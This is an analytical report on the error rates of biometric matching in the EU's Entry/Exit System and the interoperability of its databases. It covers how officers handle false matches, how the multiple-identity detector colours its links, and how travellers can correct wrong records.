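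To measure the false match rate (FMR), the system compares a traveller's sample with randomly chosen records of other people. To measure the false non-match rate (FNMR), it counts failed verifications of travellers whose identity officers confirmed by other means. The Decision calls the pairings of these travellers' samples and records "assumed" matches, because some of the travellers may be impostors.

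This is a good design because it tests the actual system at its current size instead of extrapolating from a laboratory. But if a traveller has two files, the test leaves out only the one she has just matched. If the search correctly returns the other, the test counts it as a false positive. This flaw matters because the system is meant to find second identities. NIST usually avoids the problem by testing with people who have no record in the gallery, and Grother lists duplicate files among the causes of apparent false positives. eu-LISA staff cannot easily check for it, because the system deletes the test templates automatically and the results may not contain personal information.

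The test may also miss some failures. According to eu-LISA's slides, searches include only templates above a quality threshold. This keeps smudged prints from producing false positives, but a search can't find a person whose stored prints fall below the threshold. The FNIR should count those people as missed, but the Decision doesn't specify whether it does.

### When most matches are wrong

The Decision repeats the EES law's unusual definition of the false positive identification rate (FPIR) as the share of returned matches that are false, but the test it prescribes doesn't fit that definition. The test removes the traveller's own file, so every match counts as false and the rate would be 100% whenever there was a match. The 0.1% limit therefore makes sense only as a share of searches.

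The two definitions can give very different error rates for the same system. Suppose officers search for 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 already have a file under another name. At an FNIR of 1%, the software finds 99 of them. At an FPIR of 0.1% by the usual definition, it also returns a wrong file for about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Officers therefore receive about 1,099 hits, of which 91% are wrong, and this 91% is the FPIR by the law's definition.

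The difference comes from the base rate, the share of people searched who really have another file. The same software looks far better or worse as that share changes.

| People with another file, per million searched | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | About 1,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | About 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | About 1,000 | 50% |
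| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |

If the 0.1% limit applied to matches, the software in the first example could return only about one false hit in every ten million searches. That would be 10,000 times stricter than the limit tested under the Decision.

A search can be useful even if most of its hits are false. Before the search, each traveller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having another file. After a hit, the chance is about 1 in 11, which justifies a closer look but not a refusal. An officer who believes the system is "99.9% accurate" may conclude that a traveller with a hit is almost certainly lying, when the traveller is probably telling the truth.

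A second, one-to-one check can remove most of the false hits, though it can't find a second identity by itself. If the search used only fingerprints, software could then compare the traveller's face with the photograph in the matched file. The face check would wrongly confirm about 1 in 2,000 false hits at the EES error limits for face verification, so probably none of the 1,000 false hits would pass, while about 98 of the 99 true ones would. This assumes that a stranger with similar fingerprints is no more likely than anyone else to have a similar face, which is reasonable except for close relatives.

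The same check helps much less if the search itself used faces, because the software has already picked out the closest lookalikes, and larger galleries contain closer ones. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 police photographs and put the closest wrong match from each into a photo lineup. Witnesses picked the wrong person more often, and with more confidence, when the match came from a larger gallery. A border officer has an easier task because the traveller is present, but the officer is still comparing the traveller with a face that software chose for its resemblance.

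The first EES results show why the number of searches matters. Checks found about 100 cases of identity fraud in eleven weeks. If officers ran 2 million fingerprint searches in that time, a system exactly at the legal error limit of 0.1% would have returned about 2,000 wrong files, or twenty for each case of fraud. The real number may have been much lower, because the gallery was still small and the software may be more accurate than the law requires.

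### What NIST's tests show

Recent fingerprint software performs far better in tests than the EES requires. NIST relaunched its fingerprint search test in 2025 after 13 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*. Software from the French supplier Idemia missed 0.03% of true matches at an FPIR of 0.1% or less when searching a gallery of 1.6 million using only index fingers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. The EES is allowed to miss up to 1.5% at the same FPIR, fifty times as many, although it uses four fingers.

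NIST also tests flat prints of all ten fingers, a format common at borders. Identy missed 0.01% of matches in this test, according to Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results*. Biometric Update's *0% false negative for Dermalog in NIST FRIF identification flats evaluation* reported in March 2026 that Dermalog was one of two suppliers to miss none. These results suggest that good software can now easily meet the EES limits, which date from 2019, when the prints are good. They don't show how well it performs with four prints taken in a hurry at a crowded land border.

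Face searches have improved too. In early 2023, Idemia's software correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a NIST test that searched 12 million police photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the latest version of that test and in another that used visa and border photographs. It said it had cut its errors in the second test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

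Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is free of manipulation and serious quality problems. A cooperative traveller at passport control can meet most of these conditions, but someone passing under a ceiling camera often can't.

The age of the photograph is harder to control. NIST ran 3.8 million searches against 1.6 million photographs taken at border entry. After ten years, one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men first photographed in their early teens. It was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. The EES limits the problem by deleting most files after three years, but American galleries can include much older pictures.

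One-to-one face software is now so accurate that the usual tests barely distinguish the best products. In 2023, software from the American supplier Paravision missed fewer than 0.65% of true matches in every demographic group NIST tested, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, according to Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*. The EES allows up to 1% of true matches to be missed, at an FMR fifty times higher. Another American supplier, ROC, argued at a NIST conference in 2025 that testers should now use an FMR of 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, though it acknowledged that this would require a great deal of data. ROC also found that the leading algorithms differ much more in searches than in one-to-one comparisons.

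Even an FMR of 1 in 100 million would be too high for a very large gallery, because by the formula a search of 50 million records would return a wrong person 39% of the time. By Mansfield and Wayman's rule of thumb, a tester would need about 150 billion independent comparisons without an error to confirm an FMR of 2 in 100 billion with 95% confidence. Testing with searches is much more practical, because 3,000 independent searches without a false positive are enough to support an FPIR of 0.1%. A supplier's verification score, however good, is therefore weak evidence that its software can search a national database.

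### Which travellers get the false matches

Average error rates hide large differences between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of its one-to-one face tests, explains that the two kinds of error have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can obscure the features of a dark-skinned face, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. A border force can fix much of this with better equipment.

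False matches occur even with excellent photographs, because some people look alike and because the software may not distinguish faces well in groups that were scarce in its training data. NIST measures false matches by comparing portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000.

In Grother's example of men aged 20 to 35, an algorithm at one fixed threshold wrongly matched two East European men about once in 24,000 comparisons and two West African men about once in 1,550. Both rates are small at a passport gate. But with a gallery of 1,000 men from the traveller's own group, the formula gives a false positive in about 4% of searches for an East European man and 48% for a West African man.

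He also reports that in actual searches, at a threshold meant to give an FPIR of 0.2%, one algorithm returned another East Asian woman in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery. For East European men, the corresponding rate was about 1 in 1,300. The gap was much smaller for some other algorithms, so a government can reduce it by choosing its supplier carefully. To do so, it needs results by group, because an overall FPIR does not show how much the rate differs between groups.

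The chance of a false positive also depends on the make-up of the gallery, even when the software treats every group equally in verification. Suppose that two people from the same group match falsely once in 100,000 comparisons, and two people from different groups once in a million. A gallery of 10,000 contains 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. A newcomer from group A faces 9,000 comparisons at the higher rate and has about an 8.7% chance of a false positive. For a newcomer from group B, only 1,000 comparisons are at the higher rate, and the chance is about 1.9%.

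Drozdowski and colleagues call this the "watchlist imbalance effect" and tested it on police photographs of about 13,000 people. Their software was almost four times as likely to confuse two women as two men, and it confused women with men far less often than it made either of those errors. Women had more false positives when the gallery was balanced, but men had more when it was 90% male, even though the software was better at telling men apart. No one could have predicted either result from an audit that found equal FMRs for everyone.

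At a border, this means that people from countries whose citizens travel most, or appear most often on watchlists, face more false positives. The more a watchlist concentrates on one nationality, the more innocent people of that nationality it will flag, whatever officers decide. The effect should be weaker in EES border searches, because most of this evidence concerns faces and any biometric search there uses fingerprints. It would apply fully to police searches of the EES by face alone, for which the Decision sets no limit.

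### What eu-LISA could publish

Laboratory results can't establish how accurate border searches are, but eu-LISA already has to produce much of the evidence that could. Its monthly tests should yield a false positive identification rate (FPIR) and a false negative identification rate (FNIR) for the live system, but its quarterly statistics include neither. Few figures would be needed to publish them. India reports the size of its database and the numbers of searches, false positives and missed duplicates, so anyone can recalculate the rates and judge how certain they are.

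The test results would show how well the software performs. To show how many hits are correct in practice, eu-LISA would also need to publish how many identification searches officers ran and whether each hit was correct. If most hits had linked two different people, the authorities would have reason to raise the threshold or require a face comparison before an officer acts on a hit.

Both sets of figures should be broken down by sex, age, nationality and country of capture, since one overall rate could hide another 1 in 16. They should also show how many files a search can't reach, either because officers never took fingerprints or because the prints were too poor. A system that finds 99.9% of the people it can search for still misses about a fifth of those on file if it can search for only 80% of them.

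Some missed matches would still not appear in routine statistics. The monthly test uses travellers who have just been verified and who want the software to recognise them. A person with a second identity wants to avoid a match, and may press too lightly on the scanner or damage a fingertip. Wein and Baveja built their model around this kind of opponent. The authorities could measure the difference by having volunteers register twice under different names while trying to avoid a match, and could publish how many succeeded.

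## Who bears a wrong result in verification and identification

When border software makes a mistake, the harm usually falls on either an honest traveller or the state, depending on the type of error and whether the software is doing verification or identification. Mistaking one person for another in verification mainly lets an impostor through, while the same error in identification attaches a stranger's record to an innocent traveller.

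The table covers one-to-one checks against a passport or a stored file, and searches for second identities or wanted people. A false hit occurs when a search returns someone else's record. A missed hit occurs when a search doesn't return the person's record even though it is in the gallery.

| Error | What happens next | Who bears the cost | Does the traveller learn of it? | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
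| False match in verification | The gate opens for an impostor | Mainly the state, sometimes the passport's real owner | The owner may find out on a later trip | The owner reports the misuse and asks the authorities to delete the false crossings |
| False non-match in verification | The gate stays shut and an officer takes over | The traveller loses time, and the state needs more staff | She knows that the check failed, but perhaps not why | Usually on the spot, with another attempt or another biometric |
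| False hit in identification | The officer sees a stranger's file and may question or refuse the traveller | The traveller, sometimes also the stranger | Only if the officer explains the hit | The officer rejects the hit, or the traveller challenges the decision later |
| Missed hit in identification | The officer finds no earlier record and opens a new file | Mainly the state, sometimes an honest traveller who now has two files | Usually not | A later check connects the two files |

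The last row would be different for the passenger galleries that US Customs and Border Protection uses. Honest travellers are supposed to be in those galleries, so a missed hit sends them to an officer, much as a false non-match does at a passport gate.

### When the software confuses two people

Suppose a woman travels on a passport she stole from someone who looks like her, and the owner hasn't yet reported the theft. A false match opens the gate. No officer has a reason to look at her, and she won't complain. The state bears most of the harm, because it has admitted someone without checking her real record.

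The passport's owner can suffer as well. The EES adds the impostor's entry to the owner's file, and if the impostor stays for four months, the owner will appear to have overstayed. She may not find out until an officer questions her on her next trip.

With a false hit, the innocent person is the one at the desk. Suppose a first-time visitor gives her fingerprints, and the search returns the file of a woman whom Spain refused last year. The officer now has some evidence that the visitor is hiding an earlier identity. Even a genuine passport doesn't settle the matter, because the search is meant to catch people who hold genuine passports in two names. She has to show that she is not the woman in the file, and may have nothing with her that proves it.

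If the officer accepts a false hit, the woman in the file can also be harmed. Under EES rules, officers must add a returning visitor's new name and passport to her existing file. This would put two women's journeys in one file, and each woman's stays would count against the other's 90 days. A face comparison would usually prevent the mix-up, but only if the file has a photograph and the officer checks it before acting.

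### When the software fails to recognise someone

A false non-match is the easiest of the four errors to notice and correct. The traveller sees that the gate stays shut, and an officer can compare her face with her passport. In the EES, the officer must also try fingerprints if the face comparison fails, or the other way round. Most travellers will be delayed by a few minutes, though someone with a tight connection may miss a flight.

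Even a small error rate affects many people. The European Commission expects about 300 million crossings a year, according to *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights* (2025), a guide from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights for the officials who run the system. If every crossing included a face comparison and the software missed 1% of true matches, the legal maximum, travellers would wrongly fail the check at 3 million crossings a year, though good software should miss far fewer.

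A failed verification can also lead to a more serious error, because the EES law then lets an officer search the whole database. A traveller with her own passport whom the software doesn't recognise may therefore face a false hit. People with worn fingerprints or a changed appearance are more likely to be exposed to this risk.

A missed hit mainly harms the state, which fails to notice a second identity. But honest people can also end up with two files, for example after marrying and changing their name. Pasola's *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban* (2026), an article for the British consumer group Which?, describes a problem of this kind at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. An immigration officer told a traveller that the automatic gates rejected his passport because he had "multiple EES accounts" and the gates couldn't determine which one to use.

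The officer blamed the traveller's many trips that year. Frequent travel alone shouldn't create extra files, because officers are supposed to look for an existing file before opening a new one. A mistyped passport number or a registration without fingerprints could explain the duplicate just as well as a missed biometric match. Whatever the cause, the traveller bore the consequences of a failure to connect his records.

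### Travellers whose biometrics the scanner cannot read

Some travellers get no result because they can't give usable fingerprints or the law doesn't require them. The EES exempts children under 12 and people physically unable to give prints. In its first annual report, eu-LISA (2026) counted 492,345 people exempt on these grounds between 12 October and 31 December 2025. For January to March 2026, it counted 978,940.

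Most of the almost 1.5 million people exempted are probably young children, although eu-LISA doesn't separate them from people with injuries or disabilities. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as a count of scanner failures. The EES had recorded about 13 million crossings by late December and added about 32 million by the end of March, with between three and four exemptions per 100 crossings in both periods. If each traveller entered once and left once, about 6% to 8% of travellers were exempt, which is a believable share for children alone. The number of exemptions doubled mainly because more border posts had started using the system.

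The 2025 figure leaves out travellers whom officers didn't fingerprint because biometrics were still optional. It should also leave out visa holders, who have a separate exemption. Very few people refuse outright to give biometrics. Officers recorded 13 refusals of entry for this reason in 2025.

Children, including babies, still have their photographs taken. The EES can therefore verify a child's face, but officers can't try her fingerprints if the comparison fails, and a young child's face may change a good deal in the three years that the system normally keeps a file. Families with children under 12 also can't use automatic gates at airports without splitting up, so they have to queue for an officer. The exemption from fingerprinting does spare children false hits from a fingerprint search.

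Adults can also have trouble giving biometrics. If a traveller has a bandaged hand, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' guidance for border officers suggests taking her fingerprints when she leaves. If a live photograph is too difficult, officers can copy the one in her passport chip. Before the launch, a shift leader in Bulgaria said officers had received no specific training in assessing hand impairments and added, "We just act according to our own experience."

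Someone whose prints are faint but readable may be worse off than someone who is exempt, because she has to use the scanner and it may fail at every crossing. The agency warns that biometrics can be less reliable for older people, children and people with darker skin, and it recommends giving travellers more time or help when a scan is difficult. A second biometric helps if officers accept it. At Rome's Fiumicino airport, a shift leader said that staff wouldn't force a woman to remove a face veil if her fingerprints matched.

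### Whether officers catch the errors

Border authorities can argue that these errors do little harm because trained officers catch most of them. An officer can compare faces, examine the passport and ask questions. EU data protection law also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing. When the EU Court of Justice upheld fingerprints in passports in 2013, it also relied on the closer check that officers make after a failed match.

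The argument is strongest for false non-matches, where the officer knows that something has gone wrong and has several ways to resolve it. It is weakest for false matches at automatic gates and for missed hits, because the software raises no alarm and an officer who waits for one will never review the error. This favours travellers, since the errors that reach an officer are mostly the ones that harm them. But an officer who reviews a false hit has to disagree with the software, and people find that difficult when the traveller looks like the person in the matched record.

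The July 2026 study of photo line-ups by Argueta and colleagues shows how much the resemblance matters. In the study, 104 students at the University of Notre Dame acted as witnesses. Each student learned a man's face by sorting eight photographs into two piles, four of him and four of other men. After a minute's break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time, said whether each showed the man, and rated their confidence in any choice. Every student did this for six men.

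Some line-ups included the man. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike that face-recognition software found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five pictures, called fillers, stayed the same for each man, so the size of the gallery changed only the lookalike. In the line-ups without the man, the right answer was to choose nobody.

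| Gallery searched for the lookalike | Chose the lookalike | Chose a filler | Correctly chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

The students made many mistakes even with the smallest gallery, but those mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the six pictures. With the largest gallery, they chose the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler. Enlarging the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photographs made no significant difference, so the harm appeared only with the largest gallery, which is far smaller than border databases.

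The evidence on confidence is weaker. Students who chose someone rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 6.2 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant. The experiment also used just eight men, all African American, and the students relied on memory, which a border officer doesn't have to do.

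Professionals also find the task hard. Argueta and colleagues describe an earlier study in which facial examiners compared a picture with the eight most similar passport photographs that older software had found in a gallery of more than a million. The examiners got about 70% right. A later study found that more accurate software made examiners' job harder, because the wrong candidates it returned looked more like the right person. A government therefore can't assume that better software and human review will each remove errors independently. Returning fewer candidates may help, since another experiment with professional examiners found that longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches.

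A fingerprint error from 2004 shows that several expert reviewers can make the same mistake. After the Madrid train bombings, the FBI searched its database for a print that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. One of the candidates was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners decided the print was his, and an independent expert appointed by the court agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified the print as an Algerian man's, and the FBI apologised.

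The police search in Mayfield's case used a partial print from a crime scene, whereas a border officer can take four clean prints and repeat the scan. But the reviewers in his case did not start afresh, because they knew a colleague had already declared a match. A border supervisor who reviews a hit may be in the same position, especially if the screen shows a high score and a queue is waiting.

Independent evidence is a better safeguard than another look at the same match. Indiana now requires police who used face recognition to find a suspect to have other evidence against that person before they hold a line-up. A border force could similarly require a face comparison, or a document that contradicts the traveller's story, before an officer refuses the traveller because of a fingerprint hit.

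Officers do notice mistakes in their databases. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed 177 border guards at nine crossings in 2024, before the EES began. About 27% had encountered mistakes in the Schengen Information System or other databases more than six times in the past year, and another fifth had encountered them two to five times. In an earlier report by the agency, around half of the border and visa officials interviewed acknowledged data-entry mistakes, according to Scottish Legal News' *EU report*. These answers support the authorities' claim that officers pay attention, but a survey of noticed mistakes can't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

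To measure that, a border force would have to test officers with cases whose answers it already knows. It could send volunteers through gates and staffed desks with the passports of people who resemble them, and count how many get through. In a simulator, it could show officers a mix of true and false hits under the time pressure of a busy desk. Some officers should see the software's score and others should not, to measure how much the score influences them.

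Records from real crossings would help to show what harm errors cause. For every failed verification or search hit, authorities could publish what the officer decided, how long the traveller waited and whether anyone later reversed the decision. Reversals alone would undercount officers' mistakes, because a false hit that everyone believes is never reversed. McGregor and Molnar (2023), who studied border technology with the UN human rights office, found in *Digital Border Governance* that a lack of public information made it hard to assess how such systems affect people. They wrote that only partial information was available even on which technologies states use.

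### The right person with the wrong record

Most of the EES errors that travellers reported in late 2026 were missing records of entries or exits, and none of the cases described here is a confirmed false biometric match. They still show that when an officer trusts the system, the traveller can have to prove it wrong.

In October 2026 the British novelist Jojo Moyes was flying home from a five-day trip to France when an officer at Marseille airport told her she had overstayed. Pasola reports that Moyes had spent only 23 days in the Schengen area in the past six months. The system had not correctly logged her exit from Portugal in May, so it had counted every day since then as part of her stay. A senior officer warned her that she could face a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she came back before sorting out the record.

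The error in Moyes's case was a missing exit record, not mistaken identity. Verification can make this kind of error more convincing, because a correct match assures the officer that the traveller is the person in the file, even though the file is wrong. Human review didn't reliably protect her either. The same exit was already missing when she entered France five days earlier, and evidently no one stopped her.

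Dozens of Which? readers reported similar problems. One said her elderly parents had decided not to visit Europe again after the system failed to record their exits through Bilbao. Another said officers on the border between Serbia and Romania had held a group for two hours because an entry at the Channel Tunnel had never been logged. In December, Rowland (2026), in *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers*, reported on more British travellers who faced fines and entry bans because of incorrect records. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe* (2026) warns that errors could affect thousands, though that number is a projection.

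The suspensions of biometric checks may explain some of the missing exits but don't excuse them, because officers were still supposed to record entries and exits, according to The Connexion's *French border checks*.

### How a traveller can correct a mistake

EU law gives travellers several ways to challenge a wrong record. The EES law requires authorities to tell them in writing and in plain language what data the system collects, how long it keeps the data and where to complain. Travellers can ask the authorities to show them their data and to correct or delete it, and they can complain to a data protection authority. Travellers who are refused entry can appeal under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for border checks. The appeal doesn't suspend the refusal, so they may miss their trip even if they win.

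A separate rule covers people who did overstay, but for reasons beyond their control, such as a hospital stay or a cancelled flight home. If they can show that the cause was serious and unforeseeable, the authorities must correct their data and remove them from the list of overstayers.

In its guidance on applying these rights, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights says that front-line officers should not take the accuracy of EES data for granted, and should let travellers present evidence against a presumed overstay. They should quickly correct simple mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misspelt name, and refer anything that needs investigation. When they refuse entry, they should explain how to appeal and where to get help.

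This is sensible advice, but officers were not well prepared to follow it. In the agency's 2024 research, many border guards didn't yet know how to correct EES data or what to do if someone entered it wrongly, and 45% of those surveyed wanted training on corrections and referrals. Travellers also lacked information. Only two of the nine crossings had notices or leaflets where officers carried out the first check, and 73% of guards said time pressure made it harder to inform people. Training may have improved since the launch, so a new survey would be more useful than these figures alone.

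Correcting a record can also take a lot of work. The authorities failed to record Moyes's exit, but she had to hire an immigration lawyer and prove that she had left, according to Frommer's *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You*. Portuguese officials wanted a lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of her exit, such as a boarding card. A passport stamp would once have served as proof, but the EES has mostly replaced stamps. Someone who left by car and kept no receipts might have no proof.

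A false hit would be harder still to contest. Moyes knew which trip was missing because the officers discussed it with her. A traveller wrongly matched to someone else may learn only that she has an alert or has used up her days. Unless the officer tells her that the result came from a fingerprint search, she won't know to ask for a second comparison. The most useful correction right for her would be an explanation of the match before she has to leave the border.

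The consequences can be worse for people seeking asylum. They are generally allowed to stay while the authorities examine their claim, but the EES can still list them as overstayers if nobody updates their record. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warns that this could lead to their removal to a country where they are in danger. It advises authorities to monitor whether corrections happen quickly and to train staff to prevent such listings. An EES error can also affect decisions in other asylum and immigration procedures once officials can view the same data across several systems.

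## What cross-checking adds when records are linked across systems

An officer who cross-checks a traveller by hand has to know which databases to open, have permission to open them and notice when two entries differ. The EU is building software to do much of this automatically. It could catch many of the mistakes that travellers struggle to correct, for example by comparing a mistyped birth date in a visa file with the correct one in the EES. But it could also mistakenly link the files of two different people, and officers might then attribute one person's refusal to the other.

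The project covers six databases: the EES, the Visa Information System (VIS), Eurodac, the Schengen Information System, ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN. The EU has again delayed ETIAS, an online travel permit for visitors who need no visa, according to Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026). ECRIS-TCN will show which EU countries hold criminal records on a non-EU national.

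### The four components

Four shared components connect these databases. Three are running as of December 2026.

| Component | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared biometric matching service | Stores templates from the different databases in one place and compares them | Running since May 2025 |
| European search portal | Sends one query to every database the official may use | Running since 12 June 2026 |
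| Common identity repository | Keeps names, passport details and biometrics in one file per person | Running since 12 June 2026 |
| Multiple-identity detector (MID) | Compares records across databases and stores links between them | No start date announced |

The first date comes from a Council of the EU paper (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1155* (2026) set the date for the portal, and its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1156* (2026) set the same date for the repository.

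The MID was still in development in March, according to Biometric Update's *Eu-Lisa positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026). Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* (2026) reported that eu-LISA was still working on its connection to Eurodac in June. eu-LISA expects the whole framework to be fully operational by 2027. After the MID is tested and before it opens, the law gives staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, a year to look for links among the records already on file.

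The portal saves officials from searching each database separately. An official's user profile determines which answers come back, so a border guard and an asylum officer may get different results from the same query. The portal can also search Interpol's records. *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (2019), which jointly with a companion law on police and asylum databases created the four components, requires the portal to hide the query from whoever supplied those records. Without that rule, a government that had reported a dissident's passport as stolen could learn where the dissident tried to cross a border.

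The matching service keeps each database's templates in a separate compartment, but it can search all of them at once. A combined search needs a stricter threshold than a search of one database.

The repository takes over storing identity data from every database except the Schengen Information System. Software tags each record with the name of the database it belongs to, and that tag determines who may open the record. According to *A major EU border system goes live today* (Mokrani, 2026), most travellers would notice no difference in June. The MID will change more for them, because it will record a judgement about whether two files concern the same person.

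### How a link gets its colour

Articles 25 to 36 of the regulation, the chapter *Multiple-identity detector*, set out the rules. Under Article 27, a check starts whenever an official creates or updates an EES file, a visa application, an ETIAS application or an alert on a person in the Schengen Information System. The software then runs up to three searches of the other databases: one with any biometrics in the file, one with the name, birth date and similar details, and one with the passport data.

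These searches only compare one database with another. If someone has two files in the EES, the MID doesn't compare them, so finding the duplicate still depends on the fingerprint search that officers run in the EES itself.

If a search finds a match, the software links the two files and gives the link a colour. Otherwise, the official carries on as usual.

| Colour | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
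| White | The files concern one person, who has done nothing wrong | The software if the personal details are the same or similar, otherwise a reviewer |
| Yellow | Nobody has reviewed the link yet | The software |
| Green | The files concern two different people | A reviewer |
| Red | One person is using two identities without justification, or is using someone else's identity or passport | A reviewer |

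A lot therefore depends on the word "similar". Article 30 makes a link yellow if the biometrics match and the personal details are "similar or different", while Article 33 makes it white if they are "the same or similar". Where the two overlap, Article 28 makes the link white. It also leaves the definition of similarity to the Commission, which adopted detailed rules in Regulation 2023/332. The definition works much like a matching threshold. A looser definition creates more white links that nobody checks, while a stricter one makes more people with misspelt names wait for a reviewer.

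The authority whose new entry set off the check normally reviews the link, such as the border force for an EES file or the consulate for a visa. Links to the most sensitive police alerts are an exception, including alerts on people wanted for arrest, missing people and people the police are watching discreetly. The country that issued the alert reviews those links through its SIRENE bureau, the national office that handles such alerts.

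A border guard must begin the review in the traveller's presence, let the traveller explain and take that explanation into account. The review should happen within 12 hours of the yellow link "where possible", so the traveller could still miss a connection. Article 29 gives visa applicants no equivalent right to explain, so a consulate can decide from the files alone.

### A woman with a new surname

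Suppose the MID is running and a woman from Kosovo lands in Vienna. She got a Schengen visa in 2023, shortly before Kosovo's citizens stopped needing one, and has since married and taken her husband's surname. The border guard opens her first EES file under the new name, and the matching service finds her fingerprints in the VIS under the old one.

If the rules don't treat the two surnames as similar, the link is yellow. She shows the guard her marriage certificate. The guard concludes that both files are hers and that she had a good reason to change her name, and turns the link white. She gets a written notice with a reference number, the name of the authority that decided and the address of a website where she can ask for corrections. From then on, a search that finds one file also returns the other, if the official is allowed to see both.

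If she has left the certificate at home, a guard who doesn't believe her could decide that she is using two identities "in an unjustified manner", which makes the link red. Articles 29 to 33 don't define that phrase. Women are more likely to face this problem than men because they change their surnames at marriage more often.

### Two men with the same name and birthday

In the second case, two men are called Mohammed Khan, and both have a recorded birth date of 1 January 1990. Officials often enter 1 January for people whose exact birthday nobody recorded, so such coincidences are more common than one might expect. One man is barred from the Schengen area, and the alert on him includes fingerprints. The other, an engineer, gives his fingerprints when he applies for a visa to attend a trade fair in Milan.

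The name search finds the alert, but the fingerprints differ, so the link is yellow. The consulate reviews it, concludes that the files belong to two people and turns it green. When another official's search later brings up both files, the MID will show that they belong to different men. This could spare the engineer years of questioning about someone else's entry ban. He may never learn of the link, though, because the law doesn't require anyone to tell a person about a green one.

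A traveller who shares a name and birth date with the person in an alert is worse off if the alert contains no fingerprints. The definitions of yellow and green links cover people with the same name only if their biometrics differ or they share passport data. An alert with just a name and a birth date meets neither condition. Read on its own, Article 28(3) would make this link white, because the personal details are the same. But it refers to Article 33, which doesn't list such a case. Software that followed Article 28(3) literally would record two different people as one without any review, including the people who most need a green link.

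### Two women whom the software confuses

In the third case, a first-time visitor gives her fingerprints, and the matching service wrongly links them to those of an asylum seeker in Eurodac. The women have different names and passports. The software treats this as one set of biometrics with two identities, so the link is yellow. The border guard compares the visitor's face with the photograph in the Eurodac file and sees that they are two people.

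None of the three final colours fits this case. White and red links based on matching biometrics both require the reviewer to conclude that the files belong to the same person. A green link means the files belong to two different people, but every type of green link requires the files to share either personal details or passport data, and these files share neither. The case would not meet the definition of green even if an expert later showed that the fingerprints differ.

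The sensible result is to erase the link. The MID chapter requires authorities to correct or erase green, red and white links that are wrong, but it has no such rule for yellow ones. Elsewhere in the regulation, Article 48 lets a person ask for inaccurate data in the MID to be corrected or deleted, so the visitor has a remedy if she knows about the link. But erasing the link leaves no lasting record that the software confused these two women, so the same false match could produce a new yellow link the next time an official updates either file.

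The gap probably comes from legislators' confidence in biometrics. Recital 18 of the regulation describes fingerprints and facial images as "unique and therefore much more reliable than alphanumeric data". The link colours follow from that belief, since they allow for names that coincide but not for false biometric matches. Legislators could close the gap by adding a fourth version of the green link for them.

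A false match between people with similar details would be more dangerous, because the link would turn white automatically. Twin sisters share a surname, a birth date, a nationality and usually a birthplace, and their first names may differ by only a letter or two. Their fingerprints differ, but for children under 12 the EES stores only photographs. If the service compares faces alone and the rules count the girls' first names as similar, the software could treat them as one child. No officer would review the link, and the girls' parents would not be told, because the duty to inform people about white links applies only after a manual review.

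Reviewers would not catch every false match. At the EES limit of 0.1%, 10 million new files a year would produce about 10,000 false matches. If reviewers caught 99% of them, about 100 people a year would still have a stranger's record linked to their own.

### How a mistake reaches other authorities

A failed one-to-one check at a passport gate usually has no further effect, but a wrong link between files can affect later decisions by people who had no part in creating the link. After a white or red link, the repository combines the linked data in a single file. With a white link, the databases also show officials everything they are authorised to see about that person. If the link is wrong, a consulate considering one woman's visa application may find another woman's deportation in the results.

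Officials can also spread an ordinary typing error. Suppose a consulate enters the wrong birth date in a visa file and a border guard copies it into the EES. The two databases agree, and a third official may mistake the match for independent confirmation. An automatic comparison exposes an error only if the second record comes from a separate source, such as a fresh reading of the passport chip.

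More people can see a red link than can see the records it connects. Any authority with access to at least one of the linked databases can see that the link exists and which databases it joins. A consular officer with no right to open Eurodac could therefore learn that a visa applicant has a file there, and infer that the applicant once sought asylum or crossed a border irregularly. A link to ECRIS-TCN would suggest a criminal conviction. Yellow links are much less visible, because only the reviewing authority has access to the links themselves.

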